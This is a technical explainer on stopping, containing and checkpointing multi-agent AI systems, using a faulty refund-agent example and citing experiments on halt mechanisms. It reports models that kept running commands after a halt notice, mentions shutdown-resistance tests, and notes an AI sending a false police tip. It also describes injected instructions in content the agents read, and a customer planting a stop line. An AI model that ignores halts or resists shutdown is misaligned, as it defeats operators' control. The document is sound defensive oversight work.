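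The controls in existing frameworks involved worse trade-offs. In A2A, cancelling the faulty agent prevented further harm in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything prevented it in all 42 but preserved none of the work at risk. LangGraph can return to a saved state from before the fault and rerun the later steps. This also prevented further harm, but it repeated 25 outside actions, and at the shop each repeat could pay the same customer a second time.

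The other smart-home test used real lamps and language models in 161 runs across six model setups. Agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, and the researchers inserted a false booking that either the planning agent or one room's agent would read. The model that read the false booking treated it as real in every run that included one. Without containment, agents using the Qwen model took 30 wrong actions after the alert when the planner had read the booking and 30 when the room agent had. With either version of Airlock, agents took no wrong actions after the alert on any model.

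The two versions differed in how much of the rest of the system kept working. When the planner was the source, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered. The minimum-cost cut kept the assistant running, and it answered five correctly, because only one question concerned the room with the false booking. In the smart-home software's own history, all 1,870 lamp changes matched a logged command and none of the 704 commands that Airlock held reached a lamp, which supports the claim that no command bypassed Airlock.

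### Where selective stopping fails

These results depend on every protected action passing through a program that can block it, a condition called complete mediation. If the shop has given each sub-agent its own key to the payment service, a sub-agent can send a refund without going through that program, so a cut that looks complete in the graph may not stop the refund.

The alert must also identify the right source. In the main comparisons, the researchers supplied an alert that correctly named the faulty output. In 36 runs of a harder case, the alert reported only a symptom further downstream. The controller ranked the symptom first and the true source second every time. Starting from the symptom prevented further harm in 27 runs but failed in all nine runs of the workflow where the source had also fed other branches. Similarly, if an alert at the shop named one wrong refund instead of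 the rule, the resulting stop could cover one sub-agent and miss the other nine.

Zhan and colleagues assume that agents may malfunction or follow malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but will not adapt to evade the controls. Their results therefore don't show how Airlock would perform against an agent trying to evade it, as in the shutdown tests Perez cites.

The trace can also include too much, because an agent can read something without being influenced by it. In a trial with three coding agents, three entries based on an outdated document led the controller to mark 11 of 22 entries on a shared board as tainted. An agent that opened a tainted document to repair it set off the controller again.

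Scale is the most immediate obstacle. Beyond roughly ten agents on three machines, the central controller couldn't keep up with the logs. In 22 runs with 63 agents, it was never able to confirm containment, and only one run avoided further harm. With the agents spread across 63 sites, the logs typically arrived more than fifty seconds late. The refund queue empties in thirty seconds, so a shop with that delay would have to stop every sub-agent without waiting for the trace.

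## Carrying the halt to every sub-agent

Deciding to stop all ten sub-agents does not make each of them stop. One may be waiting for the payment service, another may have started helpers of its own, and a third may have lost its connection to whatever is sending the stop. A controller, meaning a program outside the agents that carries out the halt for the operator, can deal with all of these if it works in a fixed order:

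1. Stop admitting work. The controller closes the queue, refuses requests to start new agents, and switches off any supervisor or standby that would start replacements.
2. Raise the fencing number. From then on, a gateway in front of the payment service refuses requests that carry the old number.
3. Cancel down the tree. Using a record of dispatched work, the controller cancels the orchestrator, then its sub-agents, then anything they have started.
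4. Let each agent reach a safe point before a deadline.
5. End whatever misses the deadline, including programs that the agents launched.
6. Confirm that nothing is left, which means no running process, no pending task and no message on its way to an agent.

The order matters because cancelling takes time. If the queue stayed open, a sub-agent could finish one refund and take the next before its cancellation arrived. If the fencing number rose only after the cancellations, a sub-agent that the controller reached late, or never, could keep issuing refunds.

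At the shop, closing the queue stops the sixty waiting refunds. Raising the number blocks the six refunds that sub-agents are still deciding on, because their requests will reach the gateway with the old number. Only the four requests already past the gateway can still go through.

### A record the agents cannot change

To cancel every agent, the controller needs a list of them. The orchestrator is an unreliable source for that list because it may be the agent at fault, may have crashed, may have lost the start of its transcript, or may have no record of helpers that a sub-agent started.

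Lu proposes a coordinated shutdown pattern for AI systems under test, in which the surrounding environment records the work each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks, and the permissions used for that work. The controller uses this record to determine what to cancel, which schedules to disable and what access to revoke. The record also covers agents in supporting roles, such as retrieving data or reviewing results, because they may behave unsafely too. At the shop, that would include the accounting agent.

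Lu requires that agents be unable to modify the record or the shutdown controls. A sub-agent told to tidy up finished tasks could mistakenly delete the entry for a helper that is still running, and the controller would then never cancel that helper. An agent trying to avoid the halt could delete entries on purpose.

The program that starts the agents should write each agent's entry before starting it. If it wrote the entry afterwards, a crash in between could leave an agent running with no entry. Writing it first can at worst leave an entry for an agent that never started, which is harmless to cancel. For the refund system, an entry might hold the agent's identifier, parent, machine, task and permission expiry time.

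Restate's *A remote control for your agents* (2026) describes a commercial product that could supply much of this. The product sits between the caller and the agent's code and gives every request an identifier that stays valid through retries, crashes and new releases. An operator can use the identifier to cancel, kill or pause the work, and can pause everything a given service is running with a single command. This is the vendor's own account. A program that an agent launches without going through the product would still need its own entry.

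Restate cancels an agent by raising an exception in its code, an error that the code can catch to clean up. Restate suggests using this to roll back earlier work. That may suit an agent stuck on a dead connection, but it's risky during a halt because rolling back means taking new actions. A refund sub-agent written this way might, when cancelled, reclaim money from customers, three quarters of whom received the right amount. Pausing avoids this because the work stays where it was until somebody resumes it.

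The record also makes recursive cancellation, which cancels an agent and everything below it, less fragile. Say the seventh sub-agent has started two helpers to look up old orders. If the controller cancelled only the orchestrator and relied on each agent to pass the message down, a frozen sub-agent's helpers would never get the message and would keep running. With the record, the controller can contact each agent directly. It should still start at the top, because a parent that detects that a helper has failed may start a replacement. After working through the record, the controller checks it again for new entries, and repeats this until it finds none.

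Joshi tested that stopping an agent in his harness also stops its helpers and reports who stopped them. His corner cases include a command that a helper started early and that keeps running after the stop, so the record should list commands as well as agents.

Lu notes that when task records are incomplete, a shutdown may interrupt unrelated work. For example, if the shop can't tell which programs on a server belong to the refund system, it may have to stop all of them.

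### When the stop message never arrives

Even with a complete record of the sub-agents, the controller may be unable to reach one of them. If the seventh sub-agent loses its connection to the controller but can still reach the payment service, the controller gets no reply to its cancellation message. It can't tell whether the sub-agent has crashed or is still paying refunds.

A lease deals with this by giving a permission to act that expires unless it is renewed. Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the idea in *Leases* for computers that keep local copies of shared files. A computer may rely on its copy for a limited time and must then renew the lease. If it crashes or loses contact, the rest of the system only has to wait for the lease to expire, so most failures cause delays but not wrong data. For a refund sub-agent, the lease is a permission to send payment requests, and in a halt the controller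 stops renewing it.

Suppose each lease lasts ten seconds, the clocks of the sub-agent and the controller may disagree by up to one second, and a refund request takes two seconds. The sub-agent renews its lease for the last time at second 0. By the controller's clock the lease ends at second 10, but the sub-agent's clock may not show this until second 11. If the sub-agent sends a request just before then, the refund goes through by second 13. In general,

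latest effect after the last renewal = lease length + clock error + request duration = 10 + 1 + 2 = 13 seconds.

At one refund every five seconds, the sub-agent can send at most three requests in that time, for instance at about seconds 1, 6 and 11. The expected overpayment is 3 × ¼ × $80 = $60. After refusing renewals for thirteen seconds, the controller can treat the sub-agent's payments as finished, even without a message from the sub-agent.

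This holds only if the harness checks the lease immediately before sending each request. If it checked before the model's three-second decision instead, a decision begun at second 11 could lead to a request at second 14 and a refund at second 16. The payment service must also carry out each request within two seconds. If it accepts a request and carries it out an hour later, the lease cannot stop it.

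A frozen program can break the limit as well. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that pauses while holding a lease, for instance because its language runtime is freeing unused memory. If the lease expires during the pause, the program may continue as though the lease were still valid. If the seventh sub-agent checked its lease at second 9 and its machine then froze for a minute, it would send the refund at second 69.

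Fencing numbers solve this by having the receiver check each request. Third Bit's *Distributed Lock Manager* describes a scheme in which each new holder of a lock receives a higher number than the last, and the resource behind the lock rejects requests with an old number. The locking notes for etcd, a database that programs use to coordinate, recommend the same check. At the shop, the sub-agents might attach the number 41 to every request. Once the controller raises the number to 42, the gateway will refuse the frozen sub-agent's request, however late it arrives.

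The scheme needs two changes to work for a halt. When a lock passes to a new holder, the new holder's first request can carry the higher number to the resource. After a halt there is no new holder, so the controller has to send the new number to the gateway directly. The harness must also use the number that came with the sub-agent's lease. If it looked up the latest number before each request, a sub-agent that missed the halt would pick up 42 and carry on paying.

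The number must never go down, or the gateway would start accepting old requests again. antirez, the creator of the Redis database, points out that this is hard because each new number has to exceed all earlier ones even when a network failure has split the system. A safe design may have to stop issuing numbers when it can't reach a majority of its machines, so the controller might be unable to raise the number during a serious network failure. The gateway can guard against this by refusing all refunds whenever it can't confirm the current number, but this also blocks correct refunds.

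A fencing number does nothing at a service that doesn't check it, such as an outside email provider, so leases remain useful there.

### What short leases cost

A shorter lease limits what a cut-off sub-agent can do, but it requires more renewals and makes false stops more likely. The table is for ten sub-agents that each renew their lease halfway through. The third column does not include clock error, and the last column shows the most that one cut-off sub-agent can be expected to overpay.

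| Lease | Renewals per second | Loss of contact a sub-agent can survive | Latest effect | Expected overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 10 | 1 second | 5 seconds | $20 |
| 10 seconds | 2 | 5 seconds | 13 seconds | $60 |
| 60 seconds | 0.33 | 30 seconds | 63 seconds | $260 |

With a two-second lease, a network delay of just over one second can stop a sub-agent that was working properly. If its clock ran a second fast, it would have no margin. Leases also make the agents depend on the controller. If the controller is down for longer than a lease, all ten sub-agents stop, even if no one wanted them to.

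According to study notes on *Leases*, the paper's example of a short lease is ten seconds. *Leases & fencing*, an unsigned engineering guide, says that production systems use five to thirty seconds for batch work, and less than a second where a failed leader needs replacing quickly. Ten seconds seems reasonable for the shop. Cutting the lease to two seconds would save at most $40 in expected overpayments for each cut-off sub-agent, but it would require five times as many renewals and cause more false stops. If the gateway checks fencing numbers, the shop could use an even longer lease.

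### Safe points, deadlines and what the harness reports

Most sub-agents will receive the cancellation, and the harness then has to find a safe point to stop each one. CloudWeGo's Eino lets a programmer stop an agent after the model finishes its reply, after all current tool calls finish, or at whichever of these comes first. Stopping a refund sub-agent after the model's reply is safe only if the harness doesn't then run the payment call in that reply.

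An agent stuck in a long call may never reach a safe point, so CloudWeGo advises always setting a timeout, after which Eino cancels immediately. The caller learns whether the cancellation succeeded, timed out and became immediate, or came after the agent had already finished. The controller should record this result for every sub-agent, because a timeout may leave a refund unconfirmed.

A timeout report doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Joshi gave a command a three-second limit, and his harness reported "timed out after 3s", but the command finished its work and held up the agent for 45 seconds. That was a single run, but in 15 of 88 runs, programs started by tools were still running one second after the harness had exited. He didn't measure how much longer they ran.

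Card S2 in Joshi's catalogue of harness decisions covers stopping. It lists five invariants, which are conditions that should hold after every stop. Joshi marks an invariant "Tested" if his own harness passed a test of it, and "Open" if it is unresolved or his runs showed it to be false.

| What should hold after a stop | Status in Joshi's harness |
|---|---|
| No tool starts, and no new request goes to the model | Tested |
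| The harness withdraws every open request for a person's approval | Tested |
| Helper agents stop and report who stopped them | Tested |
| The model later receives only true statements about what happened | Open, and false in his runs |
| The process runs its closing routines and exits with its stated code | Open, and false in his runs |

Both failures come from the thirty-second command that kept running after the harness had reported it as aborted. The harness waited for the command to finish and then exited with code 0, which by convention means success, so a supervising program could have treated the stopped job as completed.

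None of the five invariants requires a running tool to end, although Joshi's proposed test for the card checks for surviving processes. A harness could satisfy all five by truthfully reporting that the payment was still going through. When Joshi killed the harness outright, the command died with it in all three runs, so the gentler stop was less complete in this case. To end anything still running after the deadline, the controller should kill its whole process group, meaning the program and any programs it launched, and then check the operating system's list of processes.

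The three invariants marked "Tested" also call for some caution, because one of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs and he found no cause. Stops are prone to races, in which the result depends on which of two nearly simultaneous events comes first. If a harness checks for a stop only once per step, a tool can start just after the check, so Joshi's safer option is to check before every tool start and every model request. A person might also start an action after the stop by clicking "Allow" on an approval request still on the screen.

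False statements to the model matter most when the work resumes. If the harness tells a refund sub-agent that a person denied a payment, when the operator only stopped the system, the sub-agent may never pay a customer who is owed money. Joshi's remedy is to use different wording for an action that nobody refused, one that did not run, one that did not finish and one that another agent stopped.

### Confirming that nothing is left

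The controller can wrongly conclude that the system has stopped if it only asks every agent whether it is idle, because a message may still be in transit. Suppose the orchestrator gives a batch of refunds to sub-agent A, which passes some of them to sub-agent B and finishes the rest. When the controller asks, the orchestrator is waiting, A has finished its share, and B hasn't yet received A's message. All three correctly report that they are idle, but B starts paying refunds once the message arrives. Asking a second time helps only if the message arrives between the two checks.

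Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) solved this problem for networks of machines that pass subtasks to one another. In their scheme, the recipient of each message must return exactly one signal. Each agent counts the messages it has sent that are still unanswered. It may return its last signal only when its own work is finished and that count is zero. The table follows the three agents through the example.

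| Event | Orchestrator's unanswered messages | A's unanswered messages | Agents at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator gives A a batch | 1 | 0 | A |
| A passes some refunds to B and finishes the rest | 1 | 1 | None |
| B receives the message | 1 | 1 | B |
| B finishes and signals A | 1 | 0 | None |
| A signals the orchestrator | 0 | 0 | None |

No agent is working in three of the five rows, but the orchestrator's count has returned to zero only in the last. While the message to B is in transit, A still has one message unanswered, so A can't send its own signal and the orchestrator keeps waiting.

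Dijkstra and Scholten proved that the count at the starting point returns to zero only after all the work has ended, so the scheme never reports a stop too early. They also proved that once all the work has ended, the count returns to zero within a limited number of steps, so the orchestrator doesn't wait forever. In the table, the work ends when B finishes, and the orchestrator finds out one signal later.

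If agents can also send messages back up the tree, the order of the signals matters. Suppose B sends A a question while both are working. A must now send one signal to the orchestrator and another to B. If A answered the orchestrator first, the orchestrator's count would fall to zero while A and B were still busy. Dijkstra and Scholten therefore require each agent's last signal to be its answer to the message that first set it to work. Every busy agent is then connected to the orchestrator by a chain of unanswered messages, so once all the orchestrator's messages have been answered, no agent can be busy. The proof works for any network, including one in which messages travel in circles.

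The harness can do the counting, so nothing depends on what the models report. The shop would have to apply the scheme with some care:

- The controller should be the starting point, because the orchestrator may be faulty or already dead.
- The sixty refunds in the queue count as unanswered messages. The controller has to take them out, store them and answer them itself, or the count will never reach zero.
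- A payment request also counts as a message, with the payment service's reply as its signal. The count then stays above zero until all four in-flight refunds have an answer.

The proof assumes that every machine eventually sends its signals. A killed sub-agent never will, so the controller keeps reporting that the system hasn't stopped. This error is safer than reporting a stop too early, but somebody still has to resolve it. The controller can supply the missing signals itself once it has checked that the sub-agent's process is gone, discarded any messages addressed to the sub-agent, and followed up on the work the sub-agent had passed on.

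The scheme also counts only messages that go through the harness. It would miss a retry that a scheduler is holding until midnight, or a note left in a shared repository for another agent to find. Lu's independent verifier would check for some of these, such as the pending retry. Lu adds that in an emergency this check should follow the shutdown rather than delay it, and that passing it confirms only the conditions the verifier examined.

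### Asking the model to stop

It would be much simpler if the operator could just tell each model to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested how models respond to such a request mid-task. An agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice that the operation had been halted, with instructions to issue no further commands and report what it had done.

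In half of the halt trials, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, where a server could put it without access to the agent's conversation. In the other half, it appeared as a message in the conversation. An agent counted as stopping only if it ran no more commands.

The main experiment used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Munirathinam then repeated the command-output version with GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

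| Models | Where the notice appeared | Stopped | Mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeat | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The channel affected whether the OpenAI models mentioned the halt, but not whether they obeyed it. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, essentially the rest of the task, and when the notice was in the conversation, they then reported that someone had asked them to stop. Gemini usually stopped, but with 20 trials its true stopping rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, and Munirathinam didn't test it with the notice in the conversation.

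The task was also short and harmless. An agent with only a couple of commands left may have been finishing up rather than ignoring the notice, and the measure doesn't distinguish the two. The distinction matters less for a sub-agent that moves money, since two more commands could issue two more refunds.

Models were more willing to refuse a task at the outset. When a notice at the start of a connection said that automated access was prohibited, four of the five models tested together withdrew in 66 of 80 trials, with rates from 55% for Gemini to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fifth, Llama-3.3-70B, mostly failed to engage with the notice. A request to slow down had no measurable effect on any model. Persuading an agent not to start is therefore probably easier than interrupting it, but neither is dependable.

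Munirathinam also tried enforcing the halt in the harness. A small program scanned every tool result for the halt notice and ended the agent's loop when it found one. This stopped all 120 trials with a notice, across six models, and none of the 60 trials without one. On the same task without enforcement, the models stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini accounted for 20 of those, and the other five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in only 8 of 100. The perfect score with enforcement is expected, because the program always ends the loop when the notice appears, but the trials do show that the mechanism worked with six real models, including when they requested several tool calls at once.

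With text scanning, anyone who can put the right line into a tool result can stop the agent. At the shop, a customer could paste that line into a refund request. Munirathinam's 60 trials without a notice used only harmless output, so they don't test for this. A controller can avoid the problem by sending its stop to the harness through a separate, authenticated channel.

Partial compliance is less useful when there are several agents. If each of the ten refund sub-agents stopped 80% of the time, as Gemini did, on average two would carry on. Between them, they would pay a refund every two and a half seconds and lose $8 a second. If the sub-agents' responses were independent, all ten would stop only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Some models may also resist the halt, as in the shutdown tests that Perez cites.

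A halt instruction sent to the model therefore won't reliably prevent the next action, reach sub-agents further down, or show that anything has stopped. The shop should instead use it to ask for information that only the model can readily supply, such as what it was trying to do, which step it had reached and what it would need to clean up. Those answers may be wrong, so the shop should check them against its payment records. It can also wait until the refund system can no longer pay anyone, then put the questions to a model that has the saved transcript and no tools.

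## Capturing the state of the agents

Once the refund system can no longer pay anyone, the shop may want to question a model about what it was doing, restart the sub-agents where they stopped, or find out where the faulty rule came from. All of this depends on saved state, and some state disappears when a process ends, so the controller has to know what to save before it kills any process.

### What the state consists of

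A language model usually keeps nothing between requests, and the harness sends it the whole conversation again each time. The state that needs saving is outside the model, in places that belong to different programs and companies. Much of it is in the sandbox, the closed-off environment where an agent's tools run.

| Part of the state | Where it lives | What happens when the agent's process ends |
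|---|---|---|
| Transcript and plan | The harness's log or memory | Survive if the harness has written them to disk |
| Tool processes and their memory | The machine that runs the tools | Usually vanish, and come back only if someone repeats the steps that produced them |
| Files | The sandbox or a shared disk | Survive, unless the sandbox is disposable |
| Shared memory, such as a message board | A separate server | Survives, but other agents may keep changing it |
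| Queued messages | A queue service or the harness's memory | Survive in a queue service, vanish from memory |
| Leases, credentials and the fencing number | The controller, harness and gateway | Leases lapse, but keys work until someone revokes them |
| Model version and settings | The harness's configuration and the model provider | Survive, though the provider may withdraw the version |
| Record of effects | The harness's log, the gateway and outside services | Survives, and nobody can rebuild it from the agents alone |

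A refund sub-agent has little state to capture beyond its transcript and perhaps one unanswered payment request. A programming agent may also have a test server running and a half-finished build in memory.

To preserve an agent's transcript, the shop should save the harness's full log, not just the text that the model would receive next. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which can omit things. Joshi found cases in which the summary omitted a decision that a person had made by clicking an option and replaced an attached picture with the word "[image]". Some models also need their earlier reasoning returned to them in a signed form that the person never sees.

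Credentials need the opposite treatment. The shop has to know which keys and leases were in force, but restoring a sub-agent should not give it back access that somebody has since revoked. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's messages, pending actions and permissions in a checkpoint. When someone starts a new copy from the checkpoint, the system discards the pending actions, checks the saved permissions against current ones, and removes any that have expired or been revoked. Under this approach, a restored sub-agent at the shop would need a new lease, with fencing number 42 instead of 41.

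### Why separate checkpoints do not fit together

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state. If the controller checkpoints the agents one after another while they keep working, the copies show different moments, and a task that passes from one agent to another between checkpoints can appear in both agents' copies or in neither.

Suppose the orchestrator hands a refund for customer 17 directly to sub-agent A. If the controller saves the orchestrator just before the handover and A just after it, the refund is recorded as unsent in the orchestrator's copy and as received in A's. After a restart, the orchestrator hands the task out again, and the customer may get two refunds.

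If the controller saves A's state before the handover and the orchestrator's state after it, the refund is in neither copy. The orchestrator's copy shows the refund as sent, A's copy shows it as not yet received, and the controller didn't save the message between them, so the customer doesn't get the refund after a restart.

Counting messages exposes both errors. Let *n* be the number of messages sent according to the sender's saved state, and *m* the number received according to the receiver's. A consistent snapshot needs *n* ≥ *m*, and if *n* is larger, it must also contain messages *m* + 1 to *n*, which were in transit. In the duplicated refund, *n* = 0 and *m* = 1, which is impossible in a real system. In the lost refund, *n* = 1 and *m* = 0, which is possible, but the snapshot is missing message 1.

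### The Chandy and Lamport algorithm

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) compares recording the state of a distributed system to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The scene is too large for one photograph, the photographers can't all take their pictures at the same instant, and the birds keep moving, but the pictures still have to fit together.

Their solution uses a marker, a special message that separates what a process sent before saving its state from what it sent afterwards. Every pair of processes that exchange messages has a channel in each direction, and every process follows two rules:

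- After saving its own state, it sends a marker on each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
- When a marker arrives and the process hasn't yet saved its state, it saves it at once and records that channel as empty. If it has already saved its state, it records the messages that arrived on that channel between the save and the marker.

The table shows these rules applied to the orchestrator and two sub-agents, A and B, which can all message one another. A has just sent B a message handing over customer 17's refund, and the message has not yet arrived.

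| Event | What goes into the snapshot |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator saves its state and sends markers to A and B | The orchestrator's state |
| B receives the orchestrator's marker, saves its state and sends markers to the orchestrator and A | B's state, without customer 17. Orchestrator to B: empty |
| Customer 17's refund reaches B | B keeps a copy of the message and carries on working |
| A receives the orchestrator's marker, saves its state and sends markers to the orchestrator and B | A's state, with customer 17 handed over. Orchestrator to A: empty |
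| B receives A's marker | A to B: the message about customer 17 |
| A receives B's marker, and the orchestrator receives one from each sub-agent | The other three channels: empty |

The snapshot contains customer 17's refund exactly once, as a message in transit, so a restart can deliver that message to B. The agents did not have to stop during the recording. The snapshot may describe a combination of states that never existed at any one moment, but Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have passed through it between the start and end of the recording.

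Snapshots also give the controller another way to confirm that work has ended. Chandy and Lamport call "computation has terminated" a stable property, meaning that once it becomes true it stays true. If a snapshot shows no agent at work and no message in transit, the system had stopped by the time the snapshot was complete. Dijkstra and Scholten's message counts detect termination as it happens, whereas a controller using snapshots has to keep taking them until one shows it.

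The algorithm assumes that channels deliver every message without error and in the order sent. If A's marker overtook the message about customer 17, B would record the channel as empty and the refund would be missing again. Web requests between agents can overtake one another, so the harness would have to number its messages and hold back any that arrive early. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) raises a similar objection to using the algorithm in AI training clusters, where the network can reorder messages. It also notes that the algorithm doesn't tolerate component failures. If B froze, it would never send its markers, and the snapshot would never finish. The controller therefore needs a deadline, after which it relies on B's log instead.

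*Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) points out that each process must also save its own state in one indivisible step. An agent with gigabytes of memory and files can't do this while its tools are running, so the harness has to briefly pause the agent and its tools.

The most serious limit for the shop is that the payment service takes no part in the snapshot. Chandy and Lamport write that a process can record its own state and the messages it sends and receives, and that "it can record nothing else." For each pending refund, the snapshot can hold the request and show that no reply had come, but it can't show whether the money had moved. It also leaves out anything that happens after the recording. B may pay customer 17 a few seconds later, and a restart from that snapshot would then deliver the same refund to B again.

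### Pausing, recording or rebuilding

When the system is going to be halted anyway, pausing everything before saving any state is simpler than sending markers. If no agent is running and no message is in transit, copies of the agents' states made one after another are consistent with each other.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows this approach for a single agent. The system waits for running commands and calls to finish, and blocks new ones. It then freezes the agent's processes, saves their memory and files, records the current position in the log of calls to the outside service, and releases the processes. It treats the checkpoint as valid only if every part succeeded.

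Guo and colleagues can't freeze the outside service, so they assume that nobody else changes the part of it that the agent can see or modify. That may be true of a database that only the agent uses, but not of the shop's payment service, where banks reject refunds and customers dispute charges while the agents are paused.

At the shop, a pause means waiting about two seconds for four replies. A request that hangs would hold up the save indefinitely, so the shop's five-second deadline should apply here too. After the deadline, the controller saves the sub-agent and marks that request as unanswered.

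Recording while the agents run is better suited to routine use, before anything has gone wrong. It doesn't interrupt service, but in an emergency the system would keep losing $40 a second during the recording. The snapshot also goes out of date quickly because the agents keep working. Restoring one that is ten seconds old would mark about twenty paid refunds as unpaid.

The shop could instead rebuild the state from an append-only log, where the harness adds entries but never changes old ones. Joshi's harness works this way, and recreates its index of past chats from the log. Because the harness writes to the log as it runs, little is left to save when someone presses Stop, and the log remains even after a hard stop.

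How much of the log survives a crash depends on how the harness writes it. Joshi's harness passes each entry to the operating system, which protects the entry if the harness stops unexpectedly but not if the machine loses power. Forcing each entry onto the disk protects it in both cases but is slower. A crash can cut the last entry short, so the program that reads the log has to skip an incomplete line and keep the earlier ones. The harness should also store the results of parallel calls in the order the model made the calls. If it stores them in the order the calls finish, the model may receive a different history each time someone rebuilds the transcript.

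A log can't bring back the memory of a tool process unless someone runs the earlier steps again. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets out when a system can safely discard a sandbox and rebuild it:

- The controller holds the conversation and the progress of the work outside the sandbox.
- Each action runs as a new process and doesn't depend on a server, connection or session left open by an earlier one.
- Everything that must last is in designated folders, and a standard image can supply the rest.
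- The current action and every process it started have ended, and the controller has recorded their outcomes.

If any of these conditions fails, *TenonAgent* keeps the sandbox running. The refund sub-agents meet all four between payments if the harness keeps their transcripts outside the sandbox, but they fail the last one during a payment. It makes sense for the shop to keep a log at all times and pause the sub-agents when it halts them, so that the log only has to fill the gaps left by sub-agents that froze or crashed.

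### How long a checkpoint takes

Many agent frameworks already offer checkpoints, but these can leave out some of the system's state. Guo and colleagues note that LangChain's checkpoints save the conversation, intermediate results and workflow progress, but not running processes or anything held by an outside service. Going back to an earlier point in the conversation does not reverse a database update.

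Other systems save the whole sandbox, which requires saving memory and files together. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that if an operator restores only the files, a running process still holds contents in memory that are no longer on disk. If the operator restores only the process, it works on files that have changed since it last read them.

Dong and colleagues timed several methods on agents that were repairing software and often went back to try a different fix. The table gives the average times.

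| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files at the start, then replay earlier actions | 0.31 seconds | 14.2 seconds |
| Save process memory with CRIU, a standard Linux tool, and copy the files | 0.57 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
| CubeSandbox, which saves a whole virtual machine | 0.84 seconds | 0.64 seconds |
| E2B, which also saves a whole virtual machine | 1.07 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
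| DeltaBox | 0.011 seconds | 0.002 seconds |

Replaying was slow mainly because of the agent's own work. Rerunning the earlier actions took 51% of the restore time, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and copying files took 4%.

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. Between steps, an average of 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files changed. It also keeps a frozen copy of the process in memory and can start a new process from it almost immediately.

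These times are less impressive for an emergency stop than for the searches Dong and colleagues had in mind. The frozen copy disappears if the machine restarts. DeltaBox also writes a lasting copy with CRIU, but it does this in the background, and the eleven milliseconds don't include it. Dong and colleagues say such a copy usually takes between a tenth of a second and a second. An operator who saves a checkpoint and immediately cuts the power might therefore lose both copies. The controller should wait until the lasting copy is complete.

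Saving often enough to have a recent checkpoint when trouble starts now seems practical. Guo and colleagues saved an agent's sandbox after every tool call and measured how much total time this added compared with running the same calls without checkpoints. On nine system-administration tasks, their method added 1%, while saving everything each time added 20%. On sixteen tasks in building and configuring software, their method added less than 3%, while saving everything added 59%. Much of the saving happens while the agent waits for its model to reply, so a faster model would leave less time to save without delaying the agent.

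DeltaBox and Planarian save individual sandboxes. Agents that exchange messages would still need a common pause or a set of markers to make their checkpoints consistent with one another.

A consistent checkpoint can also preserve a mistake. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the examples of a document that has failed validation and a plan whose assumptions are out of date. At the shop, a consistent checkpoint of the ten sub-agents includes the faulty refund rule in each of them.

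### Saving evidence for an investigation

The shop wants to investigate the faulty state exactly as it was, but resume work from a clean state, without the faulty rule and preferably without old keys. It should therefore save the faulty state first, then clean a copy to resume from.

Investigators usually start with the evidence that will disappear soonest. At the shop, that means the memory of running processes, open connections, and messages waiting inside the harness. Files come next, then logs on other machines, unless those machines will soon delete them. A hard stop destroys the most perishable evidence, while freezing a process preserves its memory so it can be copied. Whether to freeze the agents before or after cutting their network access depends on what they could still do in the meantime.

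Someone must be able to show later that a saved copy of the agents' state hasn't changed. The usual method is to calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, and to keep the original file in storage that doesn't allow overwriting. Investigators then work on duplicates. An independent timestamp service can sign the hash together with the time. This proves that the file existed by then, but not that its contents were true.

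If the clocks on two machines can differ by a second, the shop can't tell from the logged times alone whether a refund at 14:00:00.5 came before or after a change to the rule at 14:00:00. Message numbers help, because an agent can't receive a message before another agent sends it.

The agents must not be able to alter the captured state. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends relying on logs kept by the system that receives an agent's requests, and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. For the shop, the payment service's list of refunds is better evidence than the agents' transcripts.

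The shop also has to keep such logs long enough to investigate incidents discovered late. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia, and that it went undetected for 72 days. In a case like that, a shop that deleted its gateway logs after thirty days would have none left to examine. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this advice, but the shop can follow it without buying Mitiga's products.

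Public guidance on evidence from AI agents is still at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the workshop, separates attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. The faulty refund rule would be a malfunction, so a shop that looked only for signs of a break-in could miss it.

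According to ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers US government contracting, participants found that incidents are hard to reproduce because an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions. Ordinary monitoring of networks and user accounts may also miss malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads. Participants asked for better preservation of evidence and for records that trace work across several agents.

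Another finding was that much of the evidence belongs to other companies. Model providers, cloud providers and resellers may hold the technical records, and a customer may have no right to see them during an incident. Participants recommended contracts that give customers audit rights and require suppliers to keep evidence. The shop would need such a clause in place before an incident to find out, for instance, exactly which version of the model its sub-agents had used. The shop couldn't save a copy of that model, but The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that in October 2026 US agencies advised AI developers to preserve model weights where an investigation needs them.

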